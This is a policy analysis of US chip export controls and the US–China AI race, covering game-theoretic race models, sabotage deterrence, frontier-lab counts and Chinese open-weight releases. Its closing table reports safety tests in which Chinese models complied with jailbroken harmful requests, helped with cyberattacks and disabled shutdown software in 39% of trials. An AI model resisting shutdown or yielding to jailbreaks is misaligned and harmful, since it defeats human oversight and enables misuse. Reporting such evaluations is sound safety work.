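Chinese developers are about seven months behind and have strong models, so they look more like a rival that still has a chance of winning. If hostility is high, slightly tighter controls could leave them just as capable and more frustrated. In Stafford and colleagues' model, controls strict enough to put winning out of reach would be safer, but chip controls alone are unlikely to produce such a long lead. The researchers warn against reading their result as advice to widen or close gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

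Their trailing state lacks knowledge of how to use the technology safely, whereas the controls deprive Chinese labs of chips. Those labs can still read published safety research, so giving them more chips would not necessarily make them more careful. But testing and monitoring models also take compute, and a lab that is short of it may cut those first.

Stafford disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues about whether the country in second place can cause the disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it cannot, because it never wins. Stafford's assumption that it can seems more realistic for the fear that an AI escapes its developers, since a careless lab can lose control of a dangerous AI even if a better one exists elsewhere.

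Their draft also shows that safety research can raise the total risk. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both states avoid using their most capable AI versions, whether behind or ahead, if each use carries a disaster risk above about 20%. If research cuts that risk to just under 17%, both start using them and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Sharing a partial safety fix with China could therefore backfire if it only made a reckless deployment look acceptable, although a large enough improvement would still help.

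### What each side knows about the other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when rivals can see each other's capabilities, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to win. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

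The researchers use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of producing missiles in huge numbers, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik illustrates the danger of openness, because its public launch in 1957 showed that the two countries were close and set off the space race. These cases show that the mechanisms can occur, but the researchers chose them to fit the model, so they don't test it.

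American companies now keep some of their strongest models from the public, so Beijing has to guess how far behind it is. A large lead can discourage China from racing only if Chinese leaders know about it. Revealing a small lead might make them race harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two developers to keep to a slower pace, since neither can easily see whether the other has sped up.

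### Sabotage in response to a decisive lead

A trailing country can also attack the leader's AI projects instead of gambling on its own. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that a state would do this if a rival came close to a decisive advantage through AI. The state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. They expect this threat to deter each side from trying to build superintelligence alone, and call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

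Hendrycks and colleagues want chip controls alongside this threat, but for a different reason than people who want a long American lead. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post defending the strategy (ASI is artificial superintelligence), says the aim is to keep large amounts of compute from rogue states and from groups such as terrorists, which governments cannot reliably deter. It compares chips to fissile material and argues that powerful countries all benefit when other governments know where their own chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues also want the United States to make more chips at home to secure its supply.

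Someone who accepts this argument has good reason to support tracking chips and stopping smugglers. They have much less reason to want a very long lead over China, because a lead that looked decisive would provoke the attack.

How likely the trailing country is to attack depends on the danger of attacking as well as on its fear of losing. Suppose sabotage would cut the leader's chance of winning from 90% to 45% but carry a 10% risk of war. Sabotage would be worthwhile only if war were less than 4.5 times as bad as losing the race, and a nuclear war would surely be worse than that. If covert sabotage carried only a 1% risk of war, it would be worthwhile unless war were more than 45 times as bad as losing.

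Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if covert sabotage stopped working. Better security and AI-driven surveillance could protect the leading projects from hackers and spies, and deterrence would then depend on threatening missile strikes. They do see an advantage in mutual deterrence over a race, because it slows both countries down.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that states would attack a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and a country seems unlikely to risk war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they think states might attack if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The United States accepted a risk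 of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A dispute over Taiwan could also turn an AI race into a war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by repeating that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. They also argue that the two sides need measures to keep the standoff stable. Their prediction is most plausible for the last stage before superintelligence. It is little help in judging whether Beijing would attack an American data centre because China's lag had grown from seven months to ten.

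Threats of sabotage might also help to enforce an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) notes proposals in which each country keeps to a deal on AI because the other could damage or destroy its projects if it broke the deal. Both countries would have to remain able to sabotage each other's projects, which is hard to combine with a strategy of making American labs secure and China weak.

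### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The models above mostly ask what rivals do without an agreement. Whether an agreement could last depends on which game they are playing.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety while its rival continues always loses by that measure, so both race. The formula has no term for a shared disaster. The paper justifies this omission by arguing that domination is an immediate danger and misaligned AI is a future one. That assumption became harder to defend after the incidents of 2026.

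Babic and Wong (2026), philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, wrote *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* after President Trump allowed sales of the H200. They call the situation a stag hunt instead, another name for the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. In Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong think the "stag" is partly using AI profitably and partly avoiding mistakes, such as escalation by a country that overestimates the threat from the other.

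They assert that cooperation pays more than winning but do not estimate by how much. A small example shows what the choice between the two games depends on. Suppose dominating the world with AI is worth 1 to a country, being dominated 0.2, a disaster 0, and restraint by both countries 0.8. Suppose also that disaster is equally likely whether one country races or both do, and that if both race, each is equally likely to win.

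| Outcome for one country | 10% risk of disaster | 30% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| It races alone | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| It holds back alone | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| Confidence in the other's restraint that it needs | No amount is enough | 74% | 40% |

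Below a 20% risk of disaster, a country would rather race alone than share restraint, so a promise to hold back is not stable without a penalty for breaking it. Above 20%, the situation is a stag hunt, in which neither country gains by breaking the promise if it trusts the other to keep it. That trust can still be hard to establish. At a 30% risk, each government has to be 74% confident that the other will keep its promise, and export controls that damage trust could easily keep confidence below that level. Convincing evidence that AI is dangerous lowers the confidence required, so it may help cooperation more than any change in the number of chips.

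Roussel and colleagues show that when the countries are nearly level and do not fear disaster enough, both race. With a wider gap, the leader can be safe enough to pause while the trailing country sees a chance to overtake it, a situation they call "Subversion". If the United States led in that situation, it would pause and China would not. If both governments feared losing control of AI strongly enough, both would pause whatever the gap.

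*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the best time for a truce is when the race is close. It compares the situation to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts at the beginning has good reason to run, but two runners who are both at the starting line should agree to cancel. The paper also warns that if either country expected the other to leap ahead, it might start a war before that happened.

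This is compatible with the result of Armstrong and colleagues, because they describe what happens when the teams cannot cancel. A close race is more dangerous without a deal but gives both sides more reason to make one. The controls widen the gap, which reduces that danger but also weakens the American motive to negotiate. The best gap for a deal may be a moderate one. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither very small nor very large.

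### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each country as a single player. Armstrong and colleagues also model races with more than two teams, and find that adding teams usually raises the risk. In that version, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the second-place team. At present, that team is usually another American company, so pushing the best Chinese lab from seven months behind to ten would not make the American leader more careful. Chinese labs also compete with each other, so Beijing's attitude to risk may differ from that of a company trying to beat Alibaba.

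Governments also don't always know who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for a state not knowing its rival's capability, but they assume that both states know how decisive the race is. A government that wrongly believes the race is almost over and that a small lead will decide it may take risks that neither the actual gap nor the stakes would justify.

The models also rest on the assumption that both players want the same prize. If Chinese leaders regard AI as an ordinary industrial technology, falling behind would lose them sales and some military strength but not their independence. They would have little reason to gamble on an unsafe system or bomb a data centre, but they might also see no reason to make concessions to avoid superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

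Chinese companies may think differently from the government. Roussel and colleagues note that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment. So at least one large Chinese company describes superintelligence as a goal, though chief executives also use such goals to attract investors and staff.

### How Chinese labs have responded so far

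Chinese labs' behavior in 2025 and 2026 does not match either prediction very well. When they could not buy enough chips, they rented them abroad, obtained smuggled ones, tried Huawei's and, according to American companies, distilled American models. Alibaba announced its large investment while the controls were in force. The labs have mainly responded by looking for other ways to keep up, an option that Armstrong and colleagues exclude by fixing each team's capability.

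Abiri cites an earlier analysis that describes two further ways Chinese companies respond to the chip controls. They "design out" American parts by replacing them, and they "design around" the rules by building products that do not need restricted technology. Both tactics make later controls less effective, but neither is reckless in itself.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, comes closest to the predicted theft, but it is far less aggressive than stealing a model's weights or sabotaging its training. It is also cheap and profitable, so Chinese labs would probably do some of it even if they could buy every chip they wanted.

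These responses don't show whether the labs have become less careful. A lab that rents chips in Malaysia may test its models thoroughly or hardly at all. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same lab's testing, security and release decisions before and after it lost access to chips, and account for its models also becoming more capable over that time.

The period is also a poor test because the American lead did not grow steadily, so Chinese labs were responding to tighter rules without falling much further behind. Their behaviour shows how they cope with scarce chips while they can still keep pace, but it is weak evidence of what they, or the Chinese government, would do if the lead grew to two years.

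## Counting the frontier developers with and without controls

Most of the race models have two players, but about eight companies were close to the frontier in late 2026. Each extra competitor can press the others to hurry, could have an accident of its own, and adds a party to any agreement. If each developer had, for illustration, an independent 2% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous system, the yearly chance of at least one such accident would be about 10% with five developers and 15% with eight. Labs that copy each other's methods probably share faults, in which case an extra lab adds less risk than this calculation implies.

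### What adding teams does in the race model

Armstrong and colleagues also solved their race model for any number of teams. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and µ. When µ is 1, the largest possible difference in skill is worth as much as dropping every precaution. When µ is 5, skill matters far more than risk-taking. The table applies their formulas with enmity set to 0.5.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
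|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each becomes less careful as the number of rivals grows. Being less careful hurts a team only if it would have won anyway, which becomes less likely as more teams join. If capabilities are public, adding teams raises the risk because the second team is then usually closer to the leader.

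The result fails when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ, the importance of skill, exceeds about 3.8.

AI companies publish test scores and watch each other closely, so the public case probably fits best, although the strongest models are increasingly secret. But the model gives each added team a random capability, so a new team may turn out to be first or second. Removing a Chinese lab known to be in sixth place would remove a possible source of accidents but leave the gap between the top two unchanged.

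### Who was at the frontier in late 2026

In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company, DeepSeek, could make models at or near the frontier. A count for late 2026 depends heavily on how far behind the frontier a developer can be and still be included.

| Furthest a developer may trail the best model | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
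| 3 months | 3 to 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 months | 4 or 5 | 3 or 4 | 0 |

These counts are rough. For the United States, *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as makers of frontier models. Meta is a plausible fifth. For China, Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm, said in an interview published by the company (Huawei, 2026) that at least three or four Chinese developers had reached the top tier. He did not name them, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are likely candidates.

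Whether Moonshot counts as a frontier developer depends on the threshold. In July, British and American government testers ran its Kimi K3 model through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest. These results make it hard to call Moonshot level with the leaders, but they can't establish how many months behind it is overall, because the exercise covered only hacking and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards.

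No other country has a developer on the list. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems. The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so cost alone would exclude most countries even without US chip controls.

### How many Chinese labs the chips could support

Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, put the baseline for training leading models at clusters of 100,000 chips in *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026). Huawei sells such clusters. Its current Ascend 950 chips have about half the speed of an H100, so 100,000 H100-equivalents for training is a stricter threshold. By the earlier formula, a developer nine months behind needs about an eighth of the leader's compute, so 100,000 H100-equivalents is enough as long as the leading American run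 uses no more than about 760,000.

ChinaTalk estimates from demand that training takes about 23% of China's chips. It counts 2.8 million H100-equivalents in the whole country, so about 650,000 would go to training, enough for six labs. The last column shows the result if China's compute doubles in a year while the threshold rises fivefold, in line with the largest training runs.

| Chip controls | Compute for training, in H100-equivalents | Most labs that could qualify | A year later |
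|---|---|---|---|
| Tight: no rented chips | 420,000 | 4 | 1 |
| As at ChinaTalk's count | 650,000 | 6 | 2 |
| Loose: rented chips and a million H200s | 880,000 | 8 | 3 |

These figures are upper limits because they are based on an even split of chips among labs. The largest companies actually hold far more than the rest. The tight case also includes China's existing stock of smuggled chips, which no new rule would remove.

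On these assumptions, China would have two fewer possible frontier developers at first, and one fewer a year later, if the rental route were closed. The rising cost of a training run excludes more labs than tightening the controls does. If training runs grew more slowly, or if a lab could reach the frontier by distillation with far fewer chips, the controls would exclude fewer labs than the table suggests.

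Liao expects six or seven frontier labs in China over the next two years, training models of 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters. This is a chip seller's forecast of its own market. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that Chinese labs still rely largely on Nvidia's chips for training and that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%. A higher price hurts a start-up more than a large company like Alibaba. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the Huawei chips, but to run its models rather than train them.

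The number of Chinese labs near the frontier seems to have grown from one to three or four since early 2025, while the controls were in force. Amodei and Liao may have used different thresholds for "near the frontier", and there might be more such labs without the controls. Still, anyone who expects the controls to leave China with no frontier developer has to explain why the number has so far risen.

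### The controls as a non-proliferation regime

The strongest argument that the controls limit the number of developers concerns countries beyond China. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls the October 2022 controls the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime for advanced chips. He compares chips to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, costly and trackable. The goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

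Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members may export nuclear material only to states that accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" on the same pattern. An international AI agency would set safety and security standards, and only countries that met them could import large quantities of advanced chips. He would build it in four steps:

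1. Give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner. Reports from six companies would be enough to start a registry.
2. Hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, and audit sellers and data centres at random.
3. Require security features in the hardware, which could include a check on the chip's location.
4. Withhold chips from countries that refuse the agency's standards.

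Belfield thinks countries would struggle to prepare for such a cut-off by stockpiling chips, since they go out of date within a few years. A country that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to keep complying.

The part of this plan that matters most for safety is that labs could earn more chips by testing their models better. Chinese labs cannot do that under the present controls, which depend on where a company has its headquarters. Belfield concedes that his agreement could antagonise China, but points out that it would at least offer a route to fewer restrictions. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China.

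The NPT also recognized five existing nuclear powers and aimed to prevent new ones. The chip controls mainly target China, which already has frontier developers, so the analogy fits the Gulf and Southeast Asia better.

### A second source of chips

A non-proliferation regime needs every important supplier to take part. The main objection to Belfield's argument is that the controls push China to build a supply chain that the United States cannot restrict, which China could later use to equip countries the United States had refused. Belfield acknowledges this incentive but wrote in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away.

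Huawei has looked for foreign customers. In June, its cloud chief for Latin America said the company was considering deploying Ascend chips there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). By September, Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's 910C chip for a $494 million government computing project (The Business Times, *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*). Malaysia's would be the first government outside China known to choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei was also bidding for a government data centre in Egypt, and Washington was preparing a rival offer.

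But Huawei has few chips to spare. In September, Eric Xu, another of its rotating chairmen, said Huawei could not meet demand in China and had no plan for a full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The company sends limited volumes to a few countries where demand is strong. Its chips also use much more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, which makes them less attractive to anyone who can buy either.

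The Malaysian project is too small to create a frontier developer. Even if the whole budget went on chips at $20,000 each, it would buy about 25,000, a quarter of what Huawei considers the baseline for a training cluster. To reach 100,000 H100-equivalents, a foreign customer would need around 200,000 Ascend 950 chips, more than a tenth of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

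The danger grows if Huawei overcomes its shortage. Bernstein projects that Chinese capacity will exceed domestic demand by 2028, which would leave a surplus to export, although a frontier run will also cost more by then. The second supply chain is therefore a serious worry for someone who expects superintelligence in 2040, but only a minor one if they expect it before 2030.

It is also unclear how much of this supply chain the controls caused. Xu said China could not accept others deciding whether to sell it chips, and that the way forward was complete self-sufficiency, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. But Huawei has faced separate American trade restrictions since 2019, three years before the chip controls began. That uncertainty weakens Nvidia's argument for selling to China, because a government determined never to depend on Washington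 again may keep funding Huawei however many H200s it can buy.

### Licences for the Gulf and Southeast Asia

The United States has used export licences to attach conditions to chips sold to the Gulf. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided the companies met security and reporting requirements. Each allocation amounts to somewhat less than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule restores licence requirements for three groups of countries, one of which includes most of the Gulf. Belfield had warned that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent such limits.

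In Southeast Asia the new rule has so far worked more like a halt on shipments. The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to suspend AI shipments to Malaysia. Operators complained that they had a deadline for licences but no instructions on how to apply. American companies are exempt, so analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect the industry to shift towards firms such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. More of the region's compute would then belong to companies that are already at the frontier or that supply frontier companies.

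Malaysia's second finance minister promised to comply with US chip curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, and the country has not defied them. A week earlier, the US had offered $50 million towards the government project for which Malaysia was considering Huawei, though The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* reports that Malaysia keeps control of procurement. Huawei's interest may well have helped Malaysia get the offer.

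Washington has also given other governments a reason to want a second supplier. In June 2026, it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses and governments in allied countries losing access without warning. They think few countries can train frontier models, but many could run existing ones on their own hardware, and Huawei's chips would be good enough for that.

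### Fewer labs or fewer countries

Chip controls can reduce the number of Chinese labs without removing China from the frontier. Scarcity favours the largest companies and gives Beijing a reason to merge projects, as in *AI 2027*. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but a merged Chinese project would be much closer to the American leader than any of its parts. If six equal labs pooled their chips, the new project would have six times the training compute of each. By the earlier formula, that is a gain of about eight months, which would erase the present American lead. Without rented chips, the merged project would still be about six months ahead of where one of the six labs is now.

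For an agreement, the number of countries matters more than the number of developers. Beijing could bind seven labs with one law, and Washington could do the same with its own labs, so another Chinese lab would mean more inspections but no new government to persuade. A frontier developer in the Gulf would bring in another government, with its own security fears and conditions for taking part.

The risk of an accident rises with the number of labs, wherever they are, and the controls don't remove any of the four or five American ones. If each lab has the illustrative 2% risk per year, removing all four Chinese labs from a field of nine would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 17% to 10%.

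A licence decision can affect these numbers in opposite ways. Refusing chips to a Malaysian operator that rents to Alibaba could leave China with one fewer frontier lab. Refusing them to an operator with no Chinese customers would have little effect on China unless the chips were likely to be smuggled. It would also give Malaysia another reason to buy from Huawei once Huawei has chips to sell.

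## Whether chip scarcity pushes Chinese labs toward open-weight models

The number of frontier labs understates how many people can use a powerful model, because a lab that publishes its weights gives the model to anyone with enough chips to run it. Some critics think the chip controls encourage Chinese labs to do this. Their argument has three steps:

1. Scarce chips reward labs for designing models that need less compute.
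2. Labs with too few chips to serve many users publish their weights, so that people adopt the models and run them on their own hardware.
3. Published models spread dangerous abilities, and no chip rule can recall them.

A lab can't recall model weights once it has published them, whatever its reason for doing so. But export controls are responsible for the release only if chip scarcity makes labs more likely to publish, and there is little evidence that it does.

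### What efficient designs save

Moonshot and Alibaba build their largest models as mixtures of experts. In these models, a router selects a few of many small sub-networks, called experts, to process each token (a word or part of a word). According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so K3.1 Pro needs about 208 billion operations per token. A model of the same size that used every parameter would need about 27 times as many. The real reduction in computation is smaller, because a conventional model could probably match K3.1 Pro with far fewer than 2.8 trillion parameters.

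The mixture-of-experts design reduces arithmetic but not memory use, because any expert may be needed for the next token. At one byte each, the parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 35 H100s. The design suits a chip like the H20, which has slow arithmetic but fast memory.

DeepSeek's work on the H800 was a more direct response to the controls. The H800 had slower links because of the 2022 rule, so chips training a model together spent longer waiting for each other's data. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that chips could compute and exchange data at the same time. If a step takes 60 milliseconds of computing and 40 of communication, overlapping them completely cuts it from 100 milliseconds to 60. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites DeepSeek's methods as an example of a company countering restrictions with innovation.

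Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and Grace Werner argued in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) that the controls had slowed China down on balance but had unintentionally made Chinese researchers in general more efficient. The efficiency claim fits DeepSeek's scheduling better than mixture-of-experts models, which Google researchers described in 2017, before the controls.

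A lab can use either technique without publishing anything. Efficiency may even weaken the motive to publish, because a lab that needs less compute per user can serve more customers itself.

### A study of open AI around US policy dates

The main statistical evidence comes from Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They studied forks, which are copies developers make of a software project on GitHub, around the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the chip rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared weekly forks with the number in the week before each event, separately for Chinese and American developers and for projects related to large language models and other projects. The other projects help to separate a reaction specific to AI from a general rise in Chinese activity.

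Jin and colleagues found that forks of AI projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among Chinese developers, or one extra copy of each project every seven weeks, and by 0.012 among American developers. The difference was largest around the rules that directly restricted advanced compute, as the scarcity hypothesis predicts.

However, a fork is a developer's copy of someone else's project, so fork counts don't directly measure whether labs decide to publish their own models. The study also assigns developers to countries by time of day, counting forks up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. If those hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group includes the whole European working day and the morning on the American east coast.

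Other events could also have caused the increase. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, about three weeks after that month's rule, and a popular Chinese model can attract Chinese developers even without export controls. Comparing AI projects with other projects does not rule this out, because a new model mainly affects AI projects.

Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese papers on saving compute increased relative to American ones after the third quarter of 2022. They measured this by subtracting the number of American papers from the number of Chinese ones, so the increase could reflect growth in Chinese AI research as a whole. Their data start in 2022, too late to show whether the trend began before the controls.

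The study shows that interest in open AI rose around certain dates, but not that the controls caused the rise. Jin and colleagues claim only an association.

### Other reasons to publish weights

American and European companies that face no chip controls also publish model weights, including Meta with Llama, OpenAI with gpt-oss, and the French company Mistral with several models. Meta had plenty of chips but was behind OpenAI, which suggests that labs publish weights because they trail the leader and want users.

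ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* gives a similar account of China. After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese labs with weaker models won attention by giving them away, and DeepSeek's success in 2025 encouraged other labs to do the same. If this account is right, the controls may still encourage open releases indirectly by keeping Chinese labs behind, but anything else that lengthened the American lead would have the same effect.

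Publishing models openly also brings business. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive thinks developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud computing, which Alibaba sells, for larger jobs. Qwen models were downloaded more than 3 billion times over six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to Hugging Face figures cited in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026). Automated systems often download the same file repeatedly, so these figures exaggerate the number of users.

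Moonshot's licence lets anyone modify and redistribute K3.1 Pro, but Metro Libre reports that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to the model. Moonshot can then earn money from the model when it runs on other companies' chips, which helps a company that is short of its own. This arrangement is the best support for the claim that scarce serving capacity encourages publication, though a start-up with few customers might choose the same licence even if chips were plentiful.

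The Chinese state has its own reasons to encourage openness, some of which predate the export controls. Jin and colleagues trace official support for open, collaborative innovation to the 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy. Xi Jinping called for open source in a July 2026 speech, but Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Xi also demanded security and controllability. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these with openness. According to ChinaTalk, the government has not paid labs to stay open on any large scale.

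Thorbecke, in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*, adds prestige and talent to the reasons Chinese labs release open models. Engineers learn by working on open projects, and labs then hire them. She also thinks free models weaken the advantage that American companies hope to gain by spending heavily on infrastructure. Prestige and recruitment would matter to Chinese labs even if they could buy all the chips they wanted.

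### Labs that now withhold their best models

Several leading Chinese labs moved towards closed models in 2026, while the controls remained in force.

| Developer | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6-Plus, spring 2026 | Withheld |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | Alibaba promised to publish them a week later |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | Withheld |
| Z.ai | GLM-5-Turbo, spring 2026 | Withheld, though the later GLM-5.2 is open |
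| Tencent and Baidu | Hunyuan flagships and ERNIE 5.0 | Withheld |
| DeepSeek | V4, April 2026 | Published |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Published after 11 days |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Published after 12 days |

Alibaba has gone back and forth on releasing the weights of its flagship models. It withheld those of Qwen3-Max in September 2025, according to Jordamøn. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Alibaba promised the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) then described a closed flagship that Alibaba charges developers to use. Meanwhile, Moonshot released the weights of its own best model, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms.

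ChinaTalk attributes the move towards closed models to a shortage of money. Chinese labs have far less funding than American ones, and giving models away does not bring in money for data centres. Chip scarcity could then push labs towards closed models, the opposite of what critics expect, because a lab that can serve only a few users has good reason to reserve its best model for paying customers.

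The companies that withhold their best models tend to be large and to have more chips than a start-up like Moonshot. That fits the scarcity hypothesis, but large companies also have more customers to charge and less need for publicity. The November rule may be a better test if it cuts off access to rented chips after February 2027. The scarcity hypothesis will be much stronger if labs that lose capacity start publishing models they would previously have sold, while labs with secure supplies do not.

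Beijing could also stop labs from releasing open models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* adds that the talks covered open models and that any limits might apply only to future ones. But Transpacifica saw Alibaba's earlier decision to withhold a flagship model as company strategy, because other labs kept publishing theirs. After a later proposal for Chinese export controls, Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could stop the releases but isn't doing so now.

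One lab is enough to keep powerful weights public. If four labs each had an independent 50% chance of publishing their best model, the chance that at least one would do so is 94%. For that chance to drop below 50%, each lab's own chance would have to fall below 16%. Alibaba's retreat therefore matters less for safety than whether Moonshot and DeepSeek follow.

### How well the safeguards hold

A company that keeps its model's weights private can filter requests, close abusive accounts and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, the only safeguards left are those trained into the model, and users can remove them with further training.

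Tests of Chinese models since 2025 have found weak safeguards, though the models have improved at refusing direct requests. In the table below, a "jailbreak" is an input written to get around a model's safeguards.

| Model and date of test | What the testers measured | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, 2025 | Compliance with malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% | 8% for US reference models |
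| Kimi K2.5, April 2026 | Refusal of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Far fewer refusals | US frontier models |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Help with cyberattacks | Helped without objecting | No comparison of refusals |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October 2026 | Disabling shutdown software after a warning | 39%, or 2% if told to allow shutdown | Earlier V4 models did worse in several other safety tests |
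| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.3% when asked directly, up to 99.4% with safeguards bypassed | None |

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, cites the DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 results in its argument for staying ahead of those labs. CAISI produced the R1 figures. Anthropic also reports that by 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations.

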